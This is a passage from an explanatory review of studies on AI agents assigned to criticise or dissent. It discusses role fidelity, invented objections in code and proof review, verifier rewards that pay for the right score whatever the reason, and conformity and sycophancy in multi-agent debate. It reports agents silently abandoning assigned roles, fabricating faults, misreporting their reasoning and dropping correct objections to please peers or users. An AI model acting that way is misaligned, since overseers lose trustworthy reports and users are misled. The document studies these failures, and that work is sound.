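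This suggests that predictable dissent can be a problem even when it is sincere. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* describes Henry Wallich, a US Federal Reserve governor who was often alone in pressing for a harder line on inflation. Nobody had assigned him to dissent, yet he complained that his repeated dissents had become ineffective. The story is an anecdote, and Wallich's colleagues may simply have disagreed with him. The article recommends that leaders rotate the role of devil's advocate, as Kevin Lofton did with his management team at Catholic Health Initiatives, a hospital group in Denver. Rotation stops people from tiring of one voice, but it does less about the problem Betts described, because a team that hears an objection at every meeting can predict it regardless of whose turn it is.

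Another approach is to have the people who made a decision argue against it. Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a contrary memo after it has researched a stock and decided to buy. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then has to answer questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can come. When asked how the memos had affected the firm's performance, Nemeth described the process but gave no figures. Experiments do provide some support for the timing. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups begin to favour confirming information once they have made a preliminary decision, which is when the firm asks for the memo.

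## How an AI agent assigned to object produces its objections

An AI critic has only its training and the text a developer gives it, whereas a human devil's advocate may know the business and care how the decision turns out. The developer's text usually includes a role instruction, the work under review and some context, such as a fact-check, earlier drafts or notes saved from other conversations. The model then writes a verdict, an argument or both.

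Role instructions differ in how much disagreement they require. In *RedDebate* (2025), agents debate to make a model's answers safer. The prompt for the "devil" agent requires it to disagree with other agents' answers "regardless of their correctness", even over flaws that are "minor or speculative", and to keep opposing those answers after they improve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let their critic decide whether it agreed with a proposed solution and then argue for its own verdict.

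Under either kind of instruction, an agent can fail to produce a substantive objection. It may drop the role and write something else, stay in the role but say nothing informative, invent a fault, or exaggerate a trivial one.

### Leaving the role

In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) measured role fidelity in TRUST, a system that grades political statements. Three agents assess each statement. A critical advocate looks for weaknesses, a balanced advocate weighs the evidence on both sides, and a charitable advocate looks for the best reading. A fixed rule then combines their scores into a grade from A to E. The grade can reflect three different perspectives, as intended, only if the agents keep to their roles.

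The experiment used 30 English statements, such as the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without costing many jobs. Each advocate assessed every statement five times, producing 150 texts per role. Another model, Mistral Large, then classified each text as legitimising the statement, delegitimising it or neutral. Dietrich designed this classifier to go by stance rather than vocabulary, since a text can use the language of criticism while defending the claim.

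The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of texts whose stance matches the assigned role. To capture how far the others strayed, Dietrich placed the roles on a line, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1. The expected drift distance is the average distance between the role an agent had and the role its text expressed:

Expected drift distance = (1/N) · Σ |expressed role − assigned role|

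It is 0 if every text keeps to its role and 2 if every text takes the opposite role. A directional drift index omits the absolute value, so negative values mean drift towards criticism and positive values mean drift towards charity. Two further measures describe how severely the charitable role fails when it fails, and how widely an agent's texts are spread across the three stances.

| Assigned role | Model | Texts read as critical | Texts read as balanced | Texts read as charitable | Fidelity | Expected drift distance | Directional drift |
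|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 0.24 | +0.24 |
| Balanced | GPT-5.2 | 17 | 133 | 0 | 89% | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Charitable | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 66 | 15 | 10% | 1.36 | −1.36 |

Agents kept to the critical role far more reliably than to the charitable one. Nearly half of the charitable texts attacked the statement, so an overseer who counted on one sympathetic reading often received a second hostile one. But each role ran on a different model, which may explain part of the gap. The charitable advocate's prompt also contained a rule that the fact-check always takes precedence, so an agent that stopped being charitable towards a refuted claim was following a higher-ranking instruction.

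Dietrich rewrote the prompt to ask for the valid core of a statement even when the facts contradicted that statement. Claude's fidelity was then 39%, while Mistral Large's was 67% in the same role. Mistral Large was also the classifier, so it was classifying its own output, which may have inflated its score.

The advocates also scored each statement's factual quality from −2 to +2. With the new prompt, Claude kept to the charitable role in every text where it scored the statement above zero, in 51% of those where it scored it zero, and in none where it scored it −1. In a separate test, the critical advocate's texts were critical in all cases where it scored the statement −2 and in 78% where it scored it −1, but in none of the 56 where it scored it zero or higher. Dietrich concludes that a model's assessment of the facts overrides its role when the two conflict, and that no prompt can prevent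 this.

The first part of that conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because the same agent produced both the score and the text. The pattern may show only that an agent's score agrees with its prose. Scores from someone who had not seen the text would be a better test. The claim about prompts is too strong, because 31% of the English texts where Mistral Large gave −1 were still charitable.

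A critic can also be right to leave its role. If the scores are taken at face value, the critical advocate in the separate test objected to about 83% of the weak statements and to none of the others. Those would be excellent hit and false-alarm rates, yet its role fidelity was only about 52%. The "devil" in *RedDebate* would score 100% for fidelity if it obeyed its prompt, but its objections would give an overseer no information. High fidelity shows that a critic is objecting, but a developer also needs to know whether it objects more to flawed work than to sound work.

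### Whether refusal is honest

Presenting the best available case for a doubtful position is not dishonest when everyone knows that this is the speaker's job, as with a defence lawyer. Some may still argue that an agent which won't argue for a falsehood is being honest, and that developers should welcome this. They are partly right, because nobody wants a model to make up evidence for a refuted claim just because its role requires a defence.

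The problem in TRUST is that the agent leaves its role without saying so. The rule that combines the scores has fixed weights, which stay the same even when the charitable advocate has turned critical. A user sees a grade that appears to rest on three perspectives, when two of them may have been the same. To be honest with its overseer, the agent would have to decline the role openly, for example by reporting "I found no honest case for this statement". That report would be useful to the user, and a developer could build the system to display it.

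Elasky and colleagues avoid the conflict by never requiring an agent to argue against its own verdict. Their critics worked on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers, and mostly erred by approving wrong answers. Invented objections to right answers were less common, especially on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues didn't compare these critics with ones told to disagree, so the freedom to agree may not explain the result. Still, the result suggests that developers should expect a critic with that freedom to miss some flaws but to raise objections that deserve attention.

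Honesty is a less convincing explanation when the role doesn't involve defending a factual error. In *Can AI agents make law?*, agents drafted a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents in 40 sessions, using six families of models. A single model played all the characters in each session. Half of the sessions included the Hegemon, an authoritarian assigned to oppose the others. Its position was politically unattractive, but no fact-check contradicted it.

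In two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every provision. Its opening proposals, written before it saw anyone else's, were already indistinguishable from those of the cooperative characters, so it had not given in to pressure from its peers. Training against authoritarian content might explain this, though the study didn't test that. In the Z-AI family, by contrast, the Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions.

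Yet the Hegemon had no detectable effect on the themes of the finished constitutions, even in the families where it really opposed the other agents. Drafts from sessions with and without it covered the same topics in similar proportions. *Can AI agents make law?* points out that one vote among six can't defeat a provision under majority rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents voted only after a neutral Secretary had written the text that the researchers analysed. The Hegemon could influence that text only through its earlier proposals and arguments, which the Secretary condensed.

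The researchers traced clauses to the opening proposals by similarity of wording, and about 7% of the clauses with an identifiable source came from the Hegemon. Most of the other debaters supplied around 15% each, but they took part in twice as many sessions. So the Hegemon contributed roughly its share of the wording without changing the mix of topics. Counting topics is a coarse test of opposition, though, since a clause about governance can disperse power or concentrate it. With only 20 sessions on each side, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect.

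### Words without a check

An agent can stay in its role as reviewer and still say nothing useful. Tanveer illustrates this with the weakest reviewer in the mathematics experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself. In one case the solution gave the answer 6, and the correct answer was 133. The review was fluent and discussed the right problem, but it reported no errors and only restated the solution's steps, including the area of a circle, declaring each one correct.

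An agent can also restate a point in the form of an objection. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system in which agents debate a scientific paper to find limitations that its authors did not mention. The researchers compared the system's criticisms with a reference list of limitations and examined 100 criticisms that matched nothing on the list. Twenty of these repeated a limitation that the debated paper already acknowledged. Such an objection is specific, true and possibly important, but it gives no new information to an editor who has read the paper.

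Another 13 of the 100 were wrong, including some that cited numbers not in the paper. The other 67 were real or plausible concerns that the list either left out or described in broader terms. Counting every unmatched criticism as an invention would therefore have overstated the number of errors almost eightfold. The researchers classified their own system's output, so a stricter reader might have accepted fewer of the 67.

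### Faults that aren't there

To see what effect false objections have, Tanveer tracked the result of every rejection in the mathematics experiment. After each rejection, the answering model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, revised its work once. The revision could correct a wrong answer, make a correct answer wrong, replace one wrong answer with another, or leave the answer unchanged.

| Reviewer | Rejections | Wrong answer repaired | Correct answer spoiled | Wrong answer replaced by another | Wrong answer unchanged | Correct answer unchanged |
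|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model itself | 59 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 9 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected more than twice as many answers as gpt-oss-20b did, but its rejections led to fewer repairs. It made 6.6 rejections for each repair, compared with 2.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Final accuracy was 52% without a review, 58% with self-review and 64% with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. The gain from self-review was small enough to be due to chance. With both reviewers, the model often replaced a rejected wrong answer with another wrong one.

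Tanveer describes two kinds of false criticism from self-review. In a fabricated justification, the reviewer finds a plausible-looking issue and supplies mathematical reasons that don't follow from the work. In a confidently wrong critique, it claims that a correct derivation contains an error and proposes a change that makes it worse. One problem asked for a number of circles, and the correct answer was 17. The reviewer objected that some circles would coincide, citing the nine-point circle from geometry, and the answering model accepted this and changed its answer to 7. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, the reviewer cited a formula without justifying it. The formula gives 42, but the correct answer is 38.

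Both objections were specific and used the vocabulary of a competent mathematician. Only someone who worked through the mathematics could have dismissed them. Tanveer chose the examples for their clarity, so they don't show how often such objections occur. Tanveer also showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because of a usage limit on one model, and some complaints about missing steps may have come from that cut.

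### Newer counts of invented faults

Jin and Chen seemed to show that models often report faults in correct code. When they asked GPT-4o only for a verdict, it rejected 26% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks. When they also asked it to explain any rejection and fix the code, it rejected 73%.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the same programs and prompts and six newer models. Across three benchmarks, the original five models had rejected an average of 42% with a verdict alone and 61% with an explanation and a fix. With the same scoring, the newer models rejected 15% and 20%, respectively.

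Farrag then checked whether the programs labelled correct really were. In one benchmark, the released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. A first audit with stronger tests removed many bad labels. Later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had survived the audit. One round of this work re-examined programs that reviewers had rejected and found 39 new defects, 29 of which a reviewer had already named. With the corrected labels, the newer models rejected 3.7% of sound programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

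Some of the 4,190 explanations that Jin and Chen classified as mistaken reasons for rejecting correct code were therefore probably accurate. Farrag did not recheck those explanations, so the number is unknown. Bad labels can't explain the whole difference, though, because the newer models also did much better on the original labels. Farrag's corrections also favour the reviewers, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected. It was more likely to clear a reviewer of a false alarm than to find a bug that every reviewer had missed.

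The newer models' objections to buggy programs were mostly substantive. When they correctly rejected a program and had to explain why, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect, as judged by other models. In 93% of these reviews, the proposed fix passed the task's tests.

The extra false alarms make a rejection less reliable. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, then by Bayes' rule a program that the reviewer rejects with a bare verdict has about a 75% chance of being buggy, compared with about 65% under the longer prompt. The longer prompt also gives the developer an explanation to check and a fix to try, which will often be worth the lower reliability. But applying the fix without checking it is risky, because 29% of the fixes for programs with no known defect failed the tests or did not run.

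These were short programs with written requirements, which are among the easiest things to review. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text notice flaws in what a user gives them. Models that caught more flawed inputs could also raise more false alarms on valid ones. The researchers had to check the valid inputs independently, because some items marked correct in the source data had defects.

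If real faults are rare, most of an evaluator's objections can be wrong even when its false-alarm rate is very low. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for education. False positives became their main kind of failure, and the researchers warn that a rate of 1% is enough to obscure the real problems and overwhelm the analysts. If one response in 1,000 has a real fault, an evaluator with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about ten false alarms for every real fault it catches.

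### What pushes a critic towards false objections

A critic's false-alarm rate can rise because the critic has become worse at telling sound work from flawed work. It can also rise because the critic has lowered its bar for objecting while its skill stays the same. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures skill separately from the bar:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here h and f are the hit and false-alarm rates, and z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. A new prompt may raise both h and f but hardly change d′, in which case the critic has only become more willing to object.

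In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models approved or rejected work that came with a record of the procedure behind it. More detailed records made the models 21 percentage points more likely to reject correct work, while their ability to tell correct work from flawed work (d′) stayed almost the same. The effect varied, and the Opus models in the experiment showed none. The errors were also easy to detect, since the evidence against the flawed work was always visible.

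Asking for explanations and fixes appears to work in a similar way. In Farrag's corrected figures, reviewers asked only for a verdict had a hit rate of 99.0% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. With the longer prompt, which also asked for explanations and fixes, the rates were 99.2% and 5.9%. The reviewers objected more often but were no better at telling flawed work from sound work, since d′ was about 4.1 with the shorter prompt and 4.0 with the longer one.

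Farrag mentions one possible reason: assistants tend to accept the premise of a request, and a request to fix some code implies that it needs fixing. If this tendency comes from training models on human approval, sycophancy towards the person giving the instruction could make a critic harsher towards the work. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment measured the prompt's effect but not why it occurred.

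A quota of objections makes explicit the assumption that there are faults to find. If a developer requires three objections to every change and the critic can find only one real fault, the other two must be trivial or invented. If the change is sound, all three must be. The maintainer has to read each one to find out whether any is real. The "devil" prompt in *RedDebate* amounts to a quota of at least one objection per answer. This argument rests on arithmetic, and how much harm a quota does in practice will depend on whether the critic marks its weaker objections as weak.

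Context from unrelated conversations can have the same effect without anyone intending it. In one experiment in *The Memory Trap*, a user described a setback caused by lax feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that somebody had approved without checking. The user was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. The model could save notes for later, and about 92% of the notes it wrote in such cases contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work.

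The researchers then loaded these notes into new conversations about other things. Without a note, none of the five models claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of a set of 40 sound arguments. With a note, the figure was roughly 65% for Sonnet 5, 60% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. The notes also affected how Opus 4.7 judged pairs of poems in which the better poem was presented as the user's. It preferred that poem in 55% of pairs without a note and 24% with one.

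A model judged whether each response asserted a flaw, so those figures depend partly on that judge. A further test with olympiad proofs needed no judge, because the researchers compared the models' grades directly with reference grades. All five models marked down fully correct proofs when they had the notes. The user's original request was reasonable, but it was for real errors to be pointed out, not imaginary ones. When the notes came from users who had asked for kindness, the models missed more real errors.

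Retaining earlier exchanges can make a critic too lenient. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that works on open mathematical problems and includes a critic. On one problem, a critic that retained the earlier exchanges accepted incomplete solutions at seven points, while a critic that had not seen those exchanges rejected all of them. On another problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged the result correct apart from minor revisions. These are single cases, but they suggest that removing the history makes a critic less likely to accept incomplete solutions without making it reliable.

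A critic that uses the same model as the author may miss an error because it shares the misconception that caused it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem when a model was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Tanveer's self-reviewer made the opposite mistake and rejected 35% of its own correct answers. The tasks differed, and this reviewer had a separate prompt that told it to accept or reject. A shared model evidently doesn't guarantee leniency. But gpt-oss-20b, the outside model, accepted 17 correct answers that the self-reviewer rejected, and rejected no correct answers that the self-reviewer accepted. Either it benefited from being a different model or it was simply a better reviewer, and an experiment with one such pair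 can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Training a critic

A developer can train a model to criticise instead of relying on a prompt. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early example from OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise. McAleese and colleagues extended the approach to code in 2024 with CriticGPT. Elasky and colleagues, who summarise both projects, note that the critics helped people but sometimes hallucinated problems. According to Farrag, the CriticGPT work also found that longer critiques could contain more invented defects and dwell on trivial ones.

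Shao and colleagues explain how a training reward can encourage this. They trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs. During training, the verifier's reward was

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s′ is the verifier's score, s is the mathematicians' score, and R_format checks that the response has the required layout. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a step. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but complains about a division by zero that doesn't occur, receives the full reward. The formula rewards the right verdict and ignores the reason for it, so training does nothing to discourage invented faults in flawed proofs.

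To close this gap, the researchers trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the problems on the verifier's list exist and whether they justify the score. Its own rating, R_meta, then becomes another factor in the reward:

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that the meta-verifier scores 0 now makes the whole reward 0, even if the score is correct. The meta-verifier's task is also simpler, because checking a problem that somebody has already pointed out is easier than finding one.

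With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to produce what the meta-verifier rates highly. The accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have seen no difference between the two versions, even though the earlier one gave worse reasons for its objections.

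## How objections are withheld or dropped during discussion

A critic can find a real flaw that never reaches the final review. Suppose five agents discuss the online shop's payment change, and one notices that it could charge customers twice after the other four have already approved it. The fifth agent may approve the change too and never mention the problem. It may raise the problem, read four confident replies and withdraw the objection. Or it may stand by the objection, but the agent that writes the summary shortens it to "some concerns about reliability". The maintainer then reads that five agents discussed the change and approved it, with no mention of the double charge.

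### Agents that state the majority's answer

Studies conflict on whether discussion makes a team of agents more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical model in which the outcome depends on how often agents hide their dissent.

Each agent in the model has a private answer and makes a public statement, and each of these is either right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the statements of several others. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer. If most of them contradict it, the agent does one of two things:

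- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer instead of its own. It then also adopts that answer in private with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may then reconsider it. The probability of this is ρ multiplied by the share of visible statements that disagree with the agent, and an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r. Since it ends up wrong with probability 1 − r, the balance of good over bad changes is the net correction rate:

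g = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

The model's main result concerns a team in which almost everyone is wrong. Will the few agents with the right answer win over the rest, or disappear? Each of them faces a wrong majority. After one round, the share of them that still privately hold the right answer is

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)[1 − ρ(1 − r)]

The first term covers agents that continued to hold the answer without stating it, and the second covers agents that stated the answer and kept it after reconsidering.

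Their statements also win converts. If every agent sees q statements, one right statement makes up 1/q of what each of its q readers sees, so it leads on average to ρ reconsiderations, of which a share r end on the right answer. Since only a share 1 − c of the right agents speak up, the converts add (1 − c)ρr. The sum is the factor by which the minority grows:

growth factor = 1 − ca + (1 − c)g

The minority grows if this factor exceeds 1, which happens when (1 − c)g is greater than ca. The withholding rate at which the two are equal is the threshold:

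c* = g/(g + a)

In this example, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, so g = 0.6, and half of the dissenters withhold their objections (c = 0.5). The table tracks 100 agents that have the right answer in a much larger team.

| After one round | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the right answer but still hold it | 25 | 5 |
| Stated the right answer and still hold it | 40 | 40 |
| Converts from the wrong answer | 40 | 40 |
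| Total holding the right answer | 105 | 85 |
| Growth factor | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Threshold c* | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The two teams withhold objections equally often, but only the one with the lower internalization rate recovers. Statements lag private answers by a round, so the factor correctly indicates whether the minority grows but overstates how fast it grows or shrinks. Above the threshold, a team can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start with it.

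If agents never internalize what they say (a = 0), the threshold rises to 1, and the team can recover as long as a few dissenters speak up. If reconsidering is no better than guessing (r = 0.5), g is 0 and a nearly unanimous wrong team can't recover, however frank its members are. Recovery therefore depends on reconsideration tending towards the truth, which the model assumes but doesn't explain.

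### Estimating the rates

To measure these rates, Mansuri and colleagues gave teams of five agents a hidden profile task. Each team acted as a hiring panel and had to choose between two candidates by counting the positive findings about each. All five agents read a briefing that contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Ordinary agents also had two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they saw the weaker candidate ahead by four to three. Up to three informed agents had four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they saw the stronger candidate ahead by five to four.

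Over three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its findings per round. In a separate query, the researchers gave the agent the same information, asked for its own answer, and promised that nobody on the panel would see it. Whenever an agent's previous private answer contradicted the majority, they counted an opportunity to dissent. If the agent then published the majority's answer, they counted this as withholding, and if its new private answer also matched the majority, they counted it as internalization too. They estimated g by comparing how often agents facing dissent changed their private answers from wrong to right with how often they changed them from right to wrong. They then used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each rate, to classify each team as above or below its own threshold.

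Across nine language models, the further a team's withholding rate exceeded its threshold, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, one of them about medical diagnosis, but was unclear on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On MuSiQue, g was negative throughout, which predicts no recovery, yet discussion still brought small gains.

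Instructions changed how often agents withheld objections. One version of the prompt called for honest answers and included the line "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Another instructed agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and listed team cohesion as part of their evaluation. Agents withheld objections least under the honesty instruction, more with no instruction, and most under the cohesion instruction. The honesty instruction also increased the gain from discussion.

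Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, withheld less than the other models. Their withholding still stayed above their thresholds under all three instructions, because their high internalization rates made the thresholds low. When the researchers switched reasoning off in five of these models and turned it down in a sixth, withholding did not change consistently, but internalization fell or stayed the same, and both g and the gain from discussion rose in all six.

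To test whether withholding causes the loss, the researchers recorded their predictions and then overwrote the public answers of agents running on four language models. Replacing every public answer with the visible majority answer (c = 1) almost eliminated the gain, but this was nearly guaranteed because they scored each team on the overwritten answers. Replacing every public answer with the agent's private one (c = 0) was a better test. This raised the gain for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had often differed. It did little for the other three models, whose answers had already matched, so a rule that agents must say what they think would not have helped them much.

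The private answer is the weakest part of the measurement. It is a response to a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that it reveals what a language model believes. The result also depended on how they asked. When they requested both answers in a single reply, the private answer usually did not yet match the majority's, so the same round counted as withholding without internalization. The estimate of c was fairly stable across the two methods, but the estimates of a, ρ and r were not, and the threshold depends on those three.

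The count of withholding also includes agents that had good reason to switch candidates. Suppose an informed agent sees five findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker. Two colleagues then each disclose their one finding for the weaker candidate, which now leads by six to five. The prompt tells agents to count the findings they can see, so the informed agent should switch. If the majority favours the weaker candidate, the researchers' method records this as both withholding and internalization. In most of the rounds they counted as withholding by reasoning models, the disclosed evidence favoured the majority. These models' high internalization rates may therefore come from careful counting of incomplete evidence as much as from deference.

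The evidence that dissent prompts correction is also weak. When the researchers shuffled the dissent in the same transcripts as a check, reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. The model underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong initial majority, because some recovered when an agent disclosed decisive evidence, which the equations leave out. It is therefore better at ranking teams than at predicting how many will recover.

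### Right answers that agents abandon

Several earlier experiments recorded only public answers and tested what happens to a right answer when other agents dispute it. Yao and colleagues introduced the term disagreement collapse for a debate that starts with the agents divided and at least one of them right, but doesn't end with all of them right. They ran five rounds of debate on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Of the debates that started this way, 86% collapsed with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and 49% with three.

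Despite its name, the measure includes debates that end with the agents still divided, not only those in which the agent with the right answer gave in. Adding a judge to the two-agent debates lowered the rate to 41%, partly because a judge has to pick an answer. Even at the 86% rate, overall accuracy was only slightly lower for the pair (83.7%) than for a single agent (85.0%), presumably because two copies of one model seldom disagree.

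Yao and colleagues investigated why agents abandoned right answers by having GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. Across their CommonsenseQA set-ups, this sycophancy score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents gave up right answers. Some of that correlation is built in, because they instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and agents that give up a right answer have usually done so.

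They also prompted agents to behave more like a "peacemaker" or a "troublemaker", on an eight-step scale. Teams of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best teams often mixed the two, though two troublemakers did best when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA. The differences were small. Accuracy for two copies of Qwen ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations, and with so many combinations, the best one may have come first partly by luck.

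*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compares majority votes before and after two rounds of debate among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA for all ten combinations of models, though often by less than the margin of error. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics problems, six combinations improved and four got worse. Agents may find it easier to expose each other's mistakes in arithmetic than in judgments about everyday life, but the experiment didn't test this.

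Agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. A critic who has found something that everyone else missed is usually in that position. When the researchers told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, the agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

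### Instability, conformity and persuasion

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The study took 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again, starting from the same first answer, in three separate conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

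In 37% of the pairs, the agent changed its answer without seeing any peer responses, which Hao and colleagues call reconsideration instability. In 29% of the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer without peers, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. The researchers call this strict conformity, because the agent had received no argument. In another 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers but adopted one of them after reading their reasoning, which looks the most like persuasion of the three patterns.

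| Kind of change | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability (no peers) | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity (answers only) | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Persuasion (only after reasoning) | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Conformity did slightly more good than harm, and persuasion did the reverse. A change of mind therefore does not always mean that an objection was lost, and it is not necessarily an improvement when it follows an argument.

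Some of the apparent conformity may be instability. Each agent answered only once in each condition, and GPT-4o doesn't always answer a question the same way twice. On another benchmark, 22% of answer pairs from identical calls differed. An agent that kept its answer in the one test without peers might have changed it in a second, so the 29% figure may overstate conformity.

In another test, the researchers constructed the peers' answers themselves. GPT-4o was right 6% of the time when none of its four peers was right, 14% with one right peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. The first right peer helped much less than the second, which suggests that a lone critic with a valid objection may have little influence if the other agents go by the balance of opinion.

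Hao and colleagues also examined what makes an agent accept a peer's wrong answer. They used questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told it that it had previously given the right answer, and showed it a wrong answer from one peer.

| What the peer supplied with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
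| A claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but wrong explanation | 87% | 37% | 54% |

GPT-4o gave way more often to text that merely resembled reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less often. All three models were most likely to accept a plausible explanation specific to the question. The texts also differed in length, so the quality of the explanation may not account for the whole effect. GPT-4o's percentages are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which it was vulnerable, but the results suggest that a critic could drop a valid objection after a specific, false rebuttal.

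Telling agents to be more independent does not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues tried this in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to follow its peers. The agents switched less often from right answers to wrong ones, but also less often from wrong answers to right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. To keep good objections and discard bad ones, the agents would need some way to tell which answers are right.

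Kumarappan and Mujoo's *Not Just RLHF* found that base models replaced right answers with wrong ones in the same pattern as finished models did, across four model families. Base models have not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards responses people approve of, so the finding challenges the view of many researchers that RLHF causes agents' deference. The later training partly reduced the problem. If the finding holds generally, a developer can't expect to eliminate deference just by changing how people rate a model's responses.

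### Agreement that starts with the user

The pressure to agree can also come from the person who asked the question. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) a multiple-choice question and a user's false claim that a certain answer was correct. Each agent first judged the claim alone, then saw the others' verdicts and could change its own over several rounds. Without further help, the agents became less accurate as the discussion continued, which suggests that agreement with the user spread between agents.

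The researchers had already measured each model's sycophancy on other questions. One measure was how often a model endorsed the user's answer on questions where it gave a different answer when asked neutrally. They used these scores to give each agent a ranking of its peers by sycophancy. With the most effective kind of score, the majority's final verdict was right 10.5 percentage points more often than with no ranking. The smallest Llama model improved by 22 points.

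The user was always wrong in this experiment, so any agent that learned to distrust peers who agreed with the user would have become more accurate. The rankings also outperformed random ones, so mentioning sycophancy can't explain the whole gain. But the experiment didn't test cases where the user was right. In those cases, a team that discounts all agreement with the user could reject a true claim, and a critic on that team would be raising false alarms.

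### Discussion compared with working alone

Agents that improve their answers through discussion might have improved as much by checking their own work. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared discussion with self-correction, using teams of ten copies of the same small model. Each agent answered once and revised its answer twice, and then the team voted. In the debate condition, agents read the reasoning of their nine peers, while in the self-correction condition each saw only its own previous answer. Another condition showed agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

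| Task and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
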